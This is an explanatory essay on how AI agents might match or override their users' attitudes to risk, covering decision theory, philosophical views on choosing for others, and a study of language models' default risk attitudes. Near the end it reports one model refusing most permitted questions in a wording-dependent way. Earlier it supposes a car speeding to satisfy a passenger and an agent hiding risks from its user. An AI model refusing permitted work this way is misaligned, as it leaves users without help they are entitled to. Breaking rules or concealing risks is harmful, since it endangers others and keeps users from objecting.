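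$$1 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 1 = 4.01.$$

A cautious person may agree with all these numbers but give less weight to improvements that might never come. One way to represent this is to square each probability:

$$1 + 0.8^2 \times 3 + 0.3^2 \times 2 + 0.01^2 \times 1 \approx 3.10.$$

The start-up is now clearly worse than the stable job. If he took the square root of each probability instead, the start-up would be worth about 4.88, and he would be risk-seeking.

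The general rule is *risk-weighted expected utility*. If a gamble's outcomes, ordered from worst to best, are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i + \dots + p_n)\,[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})].$$

The risk function $r$ turns the chance of doing at least that well into a weight between 0 and 1. If $r(p) = p$, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^k$, an exponent $k$ above 1 means risk aversion and one below 1 means risk seeking. (The appendix by Clatterbuck and colleagues has these the wrong way round.)

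To apply the rule to the Allais choices, let nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth 2, with $r(p) = p^2$. Then

$$REU(A) = 1, \qquad REU(B) = 0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.10^2 \times 1 = 0.9901,$$

$$REU(C) = 0.11^2 \times 1 = 0.0121, \qquad REU(D) = 0.10^2 \times 2 = 0.02.$$

A ranks above B and D ranks above C, which is the Allais pattern. Moving from A to B lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million from 100% to 99%, which reduces the gamble's value by 0.0199 once the probabilities are squared. Moving from C to D lowers that chance from 11% to 10%, which reduces the value by only 0.0021. In both cases, the chance of $5 million adds 0.01. Losing one percentage point therefore reduces the value over nine times as much when it removes a certainty.

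### Two itineraries

Now suppose an agent has to book a long journey, and the traveller cares only about how many hours it takes. A steady itinerary takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. A fast one has a tight connection. It takes 6 hours with probability 0.4, but 20 hours with probability 0.6. The average times are

$$0.4 \times 14 + 0.6 \times 16 = 15.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 20 = 14.4,$$

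so a risk-neutral agent books the fast itinerary and saves 48 minutes on average.

If the traveller is risk-averse with $r(p) = p^2$, and each hour has a utility of −1, the scores are

$$REU(\text{steady}) = -16 + 0.4^2 \times 2 = -15.68,$$

$$REU(\text{fast}) = -20 + 0.4^2 \times 14 = -17.76.$$

The traveller prefers the steady itinerary. To them, the fast one is as bad as a journey that always takes 17.76 hours, which is more than three hours longer than the fast one's average. The agent would be wrong even if the traveller were somewhat less cautious, because with $r(p) = p^k$, any exponent above about 1.2 favours the steady itinerary.

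The traveller might also prefer it because a 20-hour journey would make them miss a wedding. In that case, the 20-hour journey is much worse for them than its length alone would make it, and they wouldn't have the same preference on a trip without a wedding. An agent that attributed the choice to general caution would keep booking slow journeys on later trips.

### How cautious are people?

A standard way to measure caution comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Participants made ten choices between a safe option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both options had a 10% chance of the higher payment. This chance rose by 10 percentage points each time, until the last choice was between $2.00 and $3.85. A risk-neutral person takes the safe option four times and then switches to the risky one, while a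 risk-averse person switches later. Participants were then paid for one of their ten choices, picked at random.

At these low stakes, 66% of people made more than four safe choices. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payments by 20 but made them imaginary, the share was 56%. When they paid the larger sums for real, it rose to 81%. Of the 150 people who faced the larger real payments, 84 were more cautious than they had been at low stakes and 20 were less cautious. At these higher real stakes, 6% of participants made nine or ten safe choices, a pattern Holt and Laury labelled "stay in bed". With payments multiplied by 90, six of 18 people refused the risky option until the higher payment was certain.

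The participants were students and faculty at American universities, but *Attitudes toward Risk* (Binswanger, 1980) found similar caution among people with much more to lose, in 240 households in some of the poorest farming regions of India. Household members chose among gambles and had days to think them over and discuss them with relatives. At one level of stakes, they could take 50 rupees for certain or a coin toss with a higher average payout. The tosses ranged from one that paid 45 or 95 rupees to one that paid nothing or 200, and the largest prizes exceeded a month's income for an unskilled labourer.

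At the 50-rupee level, about three quarters of the 118 household heads who played chose one of two middling gambles. One paid either 40 or 120 rupees, an average of 80, and the other paid either 30 or 150, an average of 90. They could have chosen a gamble that averaged 100. About a third had been roughly risk-neutral or risk-seeking when the stakes were a hundred times smaller, but only 8.5% were at this level. Richer households were slightly less cautious, but the difference was not statistically significant.

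These experiments show that most people are cautious, but not why. Curved utility could explain the choices in principle, and Holt and Laury fit their results closely with a utility function that becomes more cautious, relative to the stakes, as payments grow. But it's odd to think that a person has noticeably less use for their fourth dollar than for their second. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that curved utility can't fully explain plausible levels of caution. For example, if curved utility were the whole explanation, a person who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, which is absurd. Holt and Laury avoid such results partly by applying utility to the money won in the experiment,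 not to a person's total wealth.

The rise in caution with the stakes is also a problem for the simplest version of Buchak's rule. If every dollar has the same utility, multiplying all the payments by 20 multiplies every score by 20 and changes no choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an alternative, *weighted-linear utility*, that attaches the extra weight to bad outcomes instead of adjusting probabilities. In one version, an outcome of $x$ dollars has the weight

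$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt[4]{x}},$$

so larger sums count for less. If utility is otherwise equal to money, a coin toss for $1 or nothing is worth 33 cents, a third of the prize. A toss for $10,000 or nothing is worth only $833, a twelfth of it. An agent that used this rule could be relaxed about a restaurant booking and careful with a pension without needing a separate setting for each.

### Gains, losses and the wording of the question

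Buchak's theory is about how a rational person may choose. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, set out to describe how people actually choose. They proposed that people judge results as gains or losses from a *reference point*, usually their current situation, and not by what they end up with. The value of a gamble is

$$V = \sum_i w(p_i)\,v(x_i),$$

where $v(x_i)$ is the value of a gain or loss and $w(p_i)$ is the weight that a person gives to its probability. As Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later summarised the theory, the value curve flattens out for both gains and losses but is steeper for losses. People therefore tend to be cautious about gains, take risks to avoid losses, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They also give too much weight to small probabilities, which Kahneman and Tversky thought might contribute to the appeal of both insurance and gambling.

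The wording of a question can change people's answers by changing their reference point. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of people preferred the certain result, but when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

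A travel agent could easily produce this effect by accident. Suppose a traveller counts each hour lost as twice as bad as an hour gained is good, and otherwise weighs time and probability linearly. If the agent presents 16 hours as the usual journey time, the steady itinerary offers a 40% chance of gaining two hours, worth 0.8. The fast one offers a 40% chance of gaining ten hours and a 60% chance of losing four, worth $4 - 4.8 = -0.8$, so the traveller picks the steady one. If the agent presents 20 hours as usual, neither itinerary involves a loss. The steady one is then worth 4.8 and the fast one 5.6, so the traveller picks the fast one.

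This traveller's real attitude to risk presumably did not change because the agent worded the question differently. Prospect theory may accurately predict the traveller's choice, but an agent that serves a person's considered interests has little reason to act on a preference that would disappear if it rephrased the question.

### Putting the risk into the utilities

The rival approach keeps expected utility and explains all of a person's caution through the utilities. On one version, the utilities include the stress Kate feels when she isn't sure of a table. On another, utilities summarise what a person would choose, so if Kate avoids the risky restaurant, its utility for her must be lower.

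The approach can even accommodate the Allais choices if we describe the outcomes differently. Someone who turns down a sure million and wins nothing has both nothing and a painful memory, whereas someone who picks D and wins nothing has only lost a gamble that was unlikely to pay off. If the two results have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. How much pain this requires depends on the other utilities. If $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2, winning nothing after choosing B has to be worth less than −9, so the regret must be more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. But if $5 million is worth only 1.11, because the first million matters most, any utility below −0.1 is enough.

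The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists this redescription as one of three responses to Allais. The other two are to reject expected utility theory, as Buchak does, and to call the preferences irrational. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility can capture every preference that Buchak's theory allows. Buchak maintains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that it cannot. Redescription clearly works for people who would feel the regret, but it's less convincing for those who wouldn't, because if a theorist may add a feature to an outcome whenever a choice doesn't fit the theory, almost no choice could count against it.

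Clatterbuck and colleagues keep risk separate from utility for a more practical reason. They add a third diner, Tate, who isn't bothered by risk but dislikes the food at restaurant A. Tate and Kate both go to restaurant B, so a single number combining taste and caution could be the same for both. But if restaurant A starts taking reservations, Kate will want to go there and Tate won't. An agent needs to know the reasons for their choices to get this right, even if both mathematical formulations predict what they do today.

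### Is caution a means or something people value?

Buchak treats a risk attitude as part of reasoning about means and ends. Once people know what they value and how likely each result is, they still have to decide how much a good chance of something wonderful makes up for a chance of something bad. Someone who ranks options by their probability-weighted average value has made that decision too. On this *instrumental* view, two people can want the same things and differ only in how they try to get them.

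Clatterbuck and colleagues test the view on Pat and Matt, who equally dislike waiting at airports and missing flights. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt only one. It's tempting to object that Pat must mind the waiting less, or mind missing the flight more. But neither has to be true. Suppose that each hour of waiting costs them both 1 and a missed flight costs 20, and that the chance of missing it is 10% for Matt's plan and 1% for Pat's. Matt is risk-neutral, so he values his own plan at −3 and Pat's at −3.2. With $r(p) = p^2$, Pat values them at

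$$-21 + 0.9^2 \times 20 = -4.8 \quad\text{and}\quad -23 + 0.99^2 \times 20 \approx -3.4.$$

They have the same likes and dislikes but rank the plans differently, so the instrumental view is at least coherent.

It may still be wrong about Pat, who may sit contentedly in the departure lounge because she no longer has to worry about her flight. On the *intrinsic* view, people value safety or risk for itself. Some value it for how it feels, and a cautious person may dread a gamble that a risk-lover finds thrilling. For others, caution is part of who they are, and they would feel alienated from a reckless choice made for them even if it turned out well.

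Unlike an intrinsic attitude to risk, an instrumental one can be criticised as a poor means to its end. If someone makes the long journey a hundred times and cares only about the total hours, always booking the steady itinerary instead of the fast one adds 80 hours on average. There is roughly an 87% chance that the fast one would have taken less time in total. An agent could show them these figures, and they might reasonably change their mind. The figures would matter much less to someone who avoids the fast itinerary because they hate wondering whether they will make the connection.

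The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends. Its defenders would say that any caution beyond what the curve of a person's utility explains is a poor way to pursue those ends. They argue, among other things, that people who follow Buchak's rule will sometimes accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Buchak replies that none of these arguments shows that only expected utility is rational. The dispute is unresolved. The hundred journeys are the most practical argument for expected utility, while Buchak's most practical argument is the once-in-a-lifetime choice, because someone who loses their only pension has no further chances over which the loss could average out.

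### The adviser's lucky gamble

The two views differ on gambles that pay off. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. She could have lost everything, but the bet succeeds and leaves her with slightly more than a safe investment would have. They ask whether she has been deprived of anything she values, which is a narrower question than whether the adviser wronged her, for example by not getting her consent.

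On the instrumental view, she has lost nothing, because her caution was only a way to get money and she now has more of it. On the intrinsic view, she has lost something, because someone took risks with her savings that she didn't want taken, even though they turned out well.

But the instrumental view doesn't have to approve of the adviser. Suppose the client has $100,000, a safe investment would turn it into $104,000, and the bet has a 96% chance of producing $110,000 and a 4% chance of leaving her with nothing. The bet is worth more on average, at $105,600. If she values every dollar alike and $r(p) = p^2$, it is worth only

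$$0.96^2 \times \$110{,}000 = \$101{,}376$$

to her, so by her own standard the adviser made the worse choice and got lucky. If he bets all her savings on the same odds every year for ten years, she has about a one in three chance of losing everything. Someone who sees caution purely as a means can therefore call him a bad adviser while denying that this particular bet cost her anything.

The intrinsic view is also more complicated if she never finds out about the bet. If she values caution because risk distresses her, she felt no distress, so it's hard to say what she lost. If caution is part of how she wants to conduct her life, the adviser still acted against it in her name. This matters for AI agents because they may make hundreds of small gambles that their users never see. An agent could spare its user distress by hiding these risks, but it could still be acting against how the user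 wants to live, and the user would be unable to object.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that the instrumental view gives an agent more room to depart from its user's attitude to risk, while the intrinsic view favours copying it. They also note that overriding someone's caution for their own good may be paternalistic on either view. Even if the caution is only a strategy, people have a claim to choose their own strategies. Many welfare economists judge people's welfare by their actual attitudes to risk mainly to avoid this kind of paternalism.

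The same person can be cautious for both reasons. Dana may avoid tight deadlines partly because she thinks reliability brings in more work. If her agent showed her that clients forgive the occasional delay and pay well for speed, she would lose that reason for caution. But she may also dislike giving her word when there is a 30% chance she'll break it, and an extra $50 per job wouldn't compensate her for that.

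## Whose attitude to risk should the agent act on?

Whatever Dana's reasons for caution, her agent has to offer the client either Friday or Monday. It could choose as she would, follow one fixed attitude to risk for all its users, or act on any attitude a reasonable person might have. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls these the *deferential*, *required* and *permissive* views. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2023) compares them for people who choose on someone else's behalf, such as doctors, relatives and policymakers.

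In Thoma's main example, a patient with a life-threatening condition values each remaining year of life equally. With the first treatment, the patient is certain to lose two years. With the second, the patient has a 10% chance of losing 18 years and otherwise loses none, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient would take the second, but a cautious one could reasonably give up two years to avoid any risk of losing 18. A doctor who defers to the patient's attitude to risk will treat these patients differently. A doctor who must always be risk-neutral gives both the second treatment, and a doctor who is free to choose may give either treatment to either patient.

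### Choosing as the user would

Two main arguments support deference. One is that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in their interest, so the first treatment is better for the cautious patient. The other is that respecting people's autonomy includes respecting how they choose to pursue their ends.

Thoma thinks both arguments work well if people value safety or risk for its own sake, but are doubtful if caution is only a strategy. If someone always takes the left of two identical lettuces, a friend who brings them the right one does not disrespect them. Caution may matter more than such a habit, for example because it is part of a person's character. But even a cautious person might want somebody more daring to act for them, much as a shy person might want a pushy lawyer. An agent that copied the cautious person's own behaviour would then get their wishes wrong.

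Copying a user's caution about one thing can also make an agent reckless about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger is extremely anxious about being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit gives it the best chance of arriving on time.

The hardest case for deference is a user with two conflicting attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is cautious about each investment and also about how much money she will have at retirement. Suppose she invests the same $10,000 every year for 30 years, taking out any gain and making up any loss. Each year she can choose a deposit that always gains $200 or a fund that is equally likely to gain $2,000 or lose $1,000. She prefers the deposit every time, but she also wants the best possible chance of gaining at least $9,000 overall, which she needs to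 retire on time.

Thirty deposits gain exactly $6,000, so she is certain to miss her target if the agent defers to her caution about each investment. If the agent always picks the fund, she gains $15,000 on average and misses the target about 18% of the time, but she also lives through about fifteen losing years, each of which she would have paid to avoid.

The philosopher Nicholas Makins argues in *Defending deference* that doctors should defer to the attitudes to risk that their patients endorse on reflection. An agent could apply this idea by showing the client both sets of figures and asking which kind of caution she wants it to follow. She might well choose the second, since she is investing for her retirement. But her answer may depend on how the agent presents the figures.

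### One attitude for everybody

Some institutions already apply a fixed attitude to risk. Health economists often measure the benefits of treatments in *quality-adjusted life-years*, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They then compare treatments by the average number of these years, which in effect treats patients as risk-neutral, whatever their own attitudes are.

AI developers often set an agent's attitude to risk without discussing it. The textbook method is to build or train an agent to maximise the expected value of a chosen objective. Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that this makes the agent risk-neutral about whatever the objective measures. A developer who never thinks about attitudes to risk has therefore probably chosen risk neutrality for every user.

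A better argument for a fixed attitude than habit comes from choices that affect several people at once. Suppose two users both love risk. One policy tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 10 units of utility and which gets nothing, and another gives each of them 5.5 units for certain. If each user gives a 50% chance of winning a weight of about 71%, they both value the toss at 7.1 units and prefer it. But however the coin lands, the toss produces 10 units in total, all for one person, while the other policy produces 11 and splits them equally. A developer who defers to both users therefore picks a policy that is certain to produce less total utility and distribute it less equally.

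Thoma reports Nissan-Rozen and Fiat's (2021) argument that avoiding such results without ever overriding a unanimous preference requires restricting choices to a single attitude to risk, either neutral or averse. They acknowledge that a duty to defer may undermine this argument when people's attitudes are known. This is a large concession here, because these two users know exactly what they are asking for.

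A fixed attitude to risk is hardest to defend when a well-informed person faces a choice only once. If the patient understands both treatments and asks for the first, a doctor who insists on the second can offer her only an average gain of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. In her own case she will lose either nothing or 18 years, and her request already expresses her attitude to that risk.

### Leeway for whoever makes the choice

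The permissive view starts from the idea that if several attitudes to risk are reasonable in our own affairs, none of them becomes uniquely correct when we act for someone else. Thoma discusses a further argument by the philosopher Luc Bovens, that people may choose more cautiously for others than for themselves because they will feel responsible if things go badly. Professionals have some of this freedom. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that doctors don't have to order every test an anxious patient wants or perform every risky operation a bold patient asks for.

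People seem to choose slightly more cautiously for others than for themselves. Pavel Atanasov combined 18 studies with 4,784 participants and found a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, as reported in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). The difference was 0.33 standard deviations when losses were possible, and there was no significant difference when people could only gain.

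When people choose more cautiously for others than for themselves, it isn't because they think others are more cautious. In the physical-safety experiments in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, participants predicted that other people would take risks similar to or greater than their own. A larger review by Polman and Wu (2020), which Thoma cites, found little relation between what people predicted others would choose and what they chose for them. These findings show that people don't usually defer to others' attitudes to risk when choosing for them, though they may be wrong not to.

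Bovens's argument transfers poorly to AI agents. A doctor has to live with the memory of a dead patient, but we have no comparable reason to give a booking agent leeway. In practice the leeway would go to its developer, who may want cautious agents to avoid lawsuits or bold ones to advertise high returns. The hard case for the permissive view is therefore a developer that makes its savings agent bolder overnight, within reasonable limits, because bold agents are selling well. The savers' wishes and circumstances haven't changed, but the permissive view gives them no complaint about the new setting itself. (They could still object if nobody told them.)

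### When the agent doesn't know its user

An agent can't defer to an attitude it doesn't know, and it knows little about a new user. How well it knows a user's attitude also varies. For about half of the people in Ellis and Huang's experiment, an AI agent learned more about their attitude to risk from their past choices than from their written description of it. Until it knows enough, an agent needs a default attitude, which may be too cautious or too bold.

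Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this with choosing between two tests for tuberculosis. One wrongly flags 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of sick people. The other wrongly flags 10% of healthy people and misses 1% of sick people. The better test is the one that makes the less serious mistake more often.

Buchak argued in 2017 that too much caution is a less serious mistake than too little. Under Buchak's *risk principle*, when we choose for another person, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should choose as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

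Buchak supports it with the example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them without seatbelts, but can stop to fix the belts and arrive late without asking anyone, even if it turns out that everybody would rather have taken the risk. Buchak's thought is that nobody could fault the driver for choosing the safer option.

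"Within reason" excludes people who consider only the worst possible outcome, but it still allows a lot of caution. Buchak tentatively suggests that giving the worse half of outcomes five times the weight of the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. An agent with that default would refuse to risk $750 on a coin toss unless it could win more than $3,750. Buchak accepts that most people are far less cautious, so the default would be wrong for most new users.

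Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. If a financial planner is more cautious than a client, the client is less likely to lose money but also less likely to get a high return, and money not gained is worth as much as money lost. The client can reasonably complain about the missed chance. They argue that treating the loss as more important already presupposes a strong kind of risk aversion, so the principle can't justify caution to anyone who isn't already cautious.

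Buchak replies that we owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off because of our choice than to someone who ends up well off but could have done even better. Telling someone who has lost their savings that the choice might have turned out brilliantly is a poor justification. This is a claim about what we owe to others, so it doesn't depend on the developer's own attitude to risk. But a critic who gives equal weight to losses and missed gains will probably reject it for the same reason as the original principle. Buchak has also compared a person's possible futures to different people with competing claims, the worst-off of whom deserve priority. Thoma responds that this would justify caution even when we know that the person is willing to take risks, whereas the principle tells us to defer to them in that case.

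The seatbelt example is also persuasive partly because a serious injury is much worse than arriving late. If the repair takes an hour and makes a passenger miss a job interview, someone might fairly fault the driver for not asking. Caution is a good default when the bad outcome is severe and the missed benefit is small, as with an unfamiliar payment request. It is a bad default for thirty years of savings, because too much caution also does severe harm there, and the saver may not notice it until retirement.

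Views also differ on whether to take risks for people in desperate situations. Thoma reports that Hecht would allow a risky choice for someone if it might lift them above the threshold of a minimally decent life, while Jonker thinks people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution.

### One driver or a hundred thousand cars

A doctor chooses for one patient at a time, whereas a developer may make the same kind of choice for every copy of an AI agent. Thoma calls the resulting difficulty the *moral proxy problem*. An AI agent may stand in for a "low-level" agent, usually the individual user, or a "high-level" one, such as the designer or regulator who controls many AI agents at once. The reasonable attitude to risk can depend on which one it represents.

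Suppose an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people facing this choice once would send the team to the first accident, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer must set a single policy in advance for a hundred independent choices like this. Always choosing the first accident would save 100 people. That looks unreasonable, because always choosing the second would save 150 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100 (Thoma puts it at under 0.5%).

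In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such encounters, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

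The smaller the risky option's advantage, the more repetitions this argument needs. If the team at the second accident had only a 34% chance of saving three people, it would still save slightly more than one on average. But over a hundred rescues, always going there would save fewer than 100 people about 46% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take more than 10,000 rescues. A designer with a few hundred cases and a small advantage therefore can't be nearly certain that the risky option will do better overall.

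There are good reasons to take the user's point of view. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and a company that lets users choose their own settings doesn't impose its view on them. It also seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that makes sense only as one of 100,000 such choices. Users are also closer to any harm, since they put the agent to work, may see what it does and have to live with the memory.

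On the other side, the designer does make all these choices at once, and would have to ignore the foreseeable extra deaths to design each car as a cautious driver would want. But letting the designer's perspective decide would give companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and their agents would make some choices that people reject even after careful thought. Thoma doesn't think a developer can avoid the problem by saying that the agent represents everyone. The people it represents would first have to settle whether they are negotiating over one encounter or 100,000.

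In both cases the people in danger are strangers to whoever makes the choice. A designer can reasonably add up their deaths because each life counts equally and none of them has a special claim on the agent. That reasoning applies less well to an agent that manages its user's own money, because the user has a special claim on that agent.

### A hundred coin tosses for one user

Clatterbuck and colleagues give an example with money. A coin toss wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would turn it down, but more of them would accept a hundred such tosses. The average result of one toss is

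$$0.5 \times \$1{,}000 - 0.5 \times \$750 = \$125.$$

(Clatterbuck and colleagues mistakenly print $250.) A hundred tosses lose money only if 42 or fewer come up heads, which happens about 7% of the time. The table shows how the bet changes with repetition. The last column gives the bet's value to a cautious person who counts every dollar equally and follows Buchak's rule with $r(p) = p^2$.

| Tosses | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Value to the cautious person |
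|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 50% | −$313 |
| 10 | $1,250 | 38% | −$292 |
| 20 | $2,500 | 25% | $306 |
| 100 | $12,500 | 7% | $7,570 |

This person would refuse a single toss but accept any series of 16 or more, while being equally cautious in both cases. An agent that takes every toss in such a series for them is following their attitude to the total, even though it may look bolder than they are. If an agent will make many similar choices for one user who cares mainly about the combined result, it can take more risk in each choice and still defer to the user. Thoma makes a similar point in a footnote about individuals who face some risky decisions very often.

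This permission applies only if the user can afford the whole series of tosses and will see it through. Someone with only $3,000 loses everything if the first four tosses are tails, which happens one time in 16, and they can't win it back on later tosses. Even a user who can afford the series has a 38% chance of being behind after ten tosses and tempted to stop.

The agent must also be right about the odds. If the true chance of heads is 40%, the bet loses $50 on average, and a series of a hundred tosses loses money about 70% of the time. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, which protects the user when the bet is favorable but makes a loss more likely when the agent has overestimated the odds. An agent should therefore have a good record of predicting such outcomes before it overrides a user's caution about individual choices.

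### A hundred users with one toss each

Now suppose a developer has a hundred users and its agents take one toss for each of them. The total has the same distribution as before, so there is again only a 7% chance of an overall loss. But about half the users, almost always between 40 and 60, will lose $750 and get nothing from the others' winnings. With a million users, the developer could be practically certain of an average gain close to $125 per user, but each user would still face a 50% chance of a loss.

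A developer could correctly report that its agents are profitable on average, but a cautious user who is offered one toss faces the same odds and stakes however many other users there are. Thoma makes the same point about the rescue and driving cases. They aren't collective-action problems, in which everyone does better if everyone accepts a common rule, so a risk-averse user has no reason of their own to agree to a risk-neutral rule.

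The developer could give them a reason by pooling their gains and losses. If exactly half the users win and each winner passes $875 to a loser, everybody ends up with $125. More generally, each member of such a pool would gain $125 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. Insurers and investment funds work roughly like this. A developer that wants to be risk-neutral on its users' behalf could offer to compensate those who lose, but only for losses that money can replace, unlike the harm from a failed operation.

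Even a shared pool doesn't help much if its members win and lose together. If all hundred agents bet on the same coin toss, they are in effect making one very large bet, which loses half the time. A correlation of just 0.1 between any two users' results raises the chance of an overall loss from 7% to roughly a third. Agents built on the same model may well buy the same shares, so a developer with a million users may have far fewer independent bets than it thinks.

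## Can an agent match its user's attitude to risk?

Agents built on the same model also start out with the same attitude to risk, whoever they work for. To be as cautious as Kate, her agent has to find out how cautious she is and act on that instead of its model's default attitude.

### What models do when nobody tells them

Mikaelson and colleagues measured the default attitudes to risk of nine models in November 2026. In the basic version of their test, a model chooses between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with an equal chance of paying 20 tokens or nothing. They repeated each choice 50 times to find the model's certainty equivalent, the amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure thing. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but accepts 10 scores about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. Kate, who valued a coin toss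 at half its average payoff, would score 5.

OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards risk neutrality. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. The smaller versions' scores changed more erratically, but those of the GPT-5.6 generation were all within half a token of neutral. In a separate comparison of one older and one newer model from each of seven families, the newer model chose the option with the higher average payoff more often in six of them.

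Large sums of money made the leading models more cautious. In the tests, each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its average, and the averages ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the gamble. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure rose from about 5% to 15%. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10% to 24%, so Sonnet would accept roughly $7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

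People also become more cautious as the stakes rise, so some users will welcome this. But someone who tries an agent with $1,000 and likes how bold it is can't assume it will be equally bold with their retirement savings.

Mikaelson and colleagues then varied whether the tokens would go to the model itself, a person or another AI. When a model chose for somebody else, the researchers asked it to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Five of the nine models changed their choices.

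| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B behaved much like GPT-5.6 and stayed near 9.5 whoever they chose for. All five models that changed were most cautious when they chose for a person. Most people are risk-averse, so caution is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but it can be wrong for a particular person. Kimi's 7.76, for example, is too cautious for Nate and not nearly cautious enough for Kate. When the researchers added that each token was worth $10 to the person, Gemini and Sonnet also became more cautious, while GPT-5.6 still did not change.

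### Why newer models are closer to neutral

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models increasingly make such choices by calculating the average payoff of each option and picking the option with the higher average. This would explain why models have become both more risk-neutral and more stable, since the calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. The early models were closer to risk-neutral when they were given all the options together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

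The older models could calculate average payoffs, though. Two other language models examined 13,538 replies in which a model had turned down the higher average. In most of the models studied, at least 93% of these replies stated an average payoff, which was rarely wrong. But the older models more often let the story behind the gamble outweigh the average. Among the GPT family's replies that chose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% to 93%. A model's written reasoning does not always determine its choice, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

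Claude Opus 5, unlike the other leading models, was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one of them, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund with a guaranteed return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus reasoned that pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were also strongly risk-averse in this scenario, but in none of the others.

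Opus's answer probably doesn't reveal an attitude to risk. If a shortfall hurts the user more than an equal surplus helps, an agent that maximises expected utility will also choose the safe fund. The models that only compare percentages may be making a more basic mistake than lacking caution, because they treat the stated figures as utilities. That mistake would harm a user as much as the wrong attitude to risk would.

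Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four leading models tested for stability. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens between repeats, compared with less than 0.04 for the others. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but a higher standard deviation means the opposite.) Its certainty equivalent also shifted by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, and such variation makes an agent hard to calibrate. But the other models' stability is less of an advantage than it seems, because their answers stay the same partly as a result of leaving the user out of the calculation.

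The researchers left the newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused 69% of the time when it had to choose for a person. In a scenario about an AI system's own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time if the prompt described the gamble first and 1% if it described the sure option first. Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 questions. A settled objection shouldn't depend on the order of the options, so the refusals look like a reaction to the wording, possibly by a safety filter that blocks answers without explanation. The study did not test OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so it is unclear whether the drift towards neutrality continued in them.

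The method has other limits. Every gamble had even odds, so the results don't show how models treat a 1% chance of disaster. The payoffs were also imaginary, and a model may act differently when it controls a bank account than when it answers questions about tokens.

### Quick answers and poker

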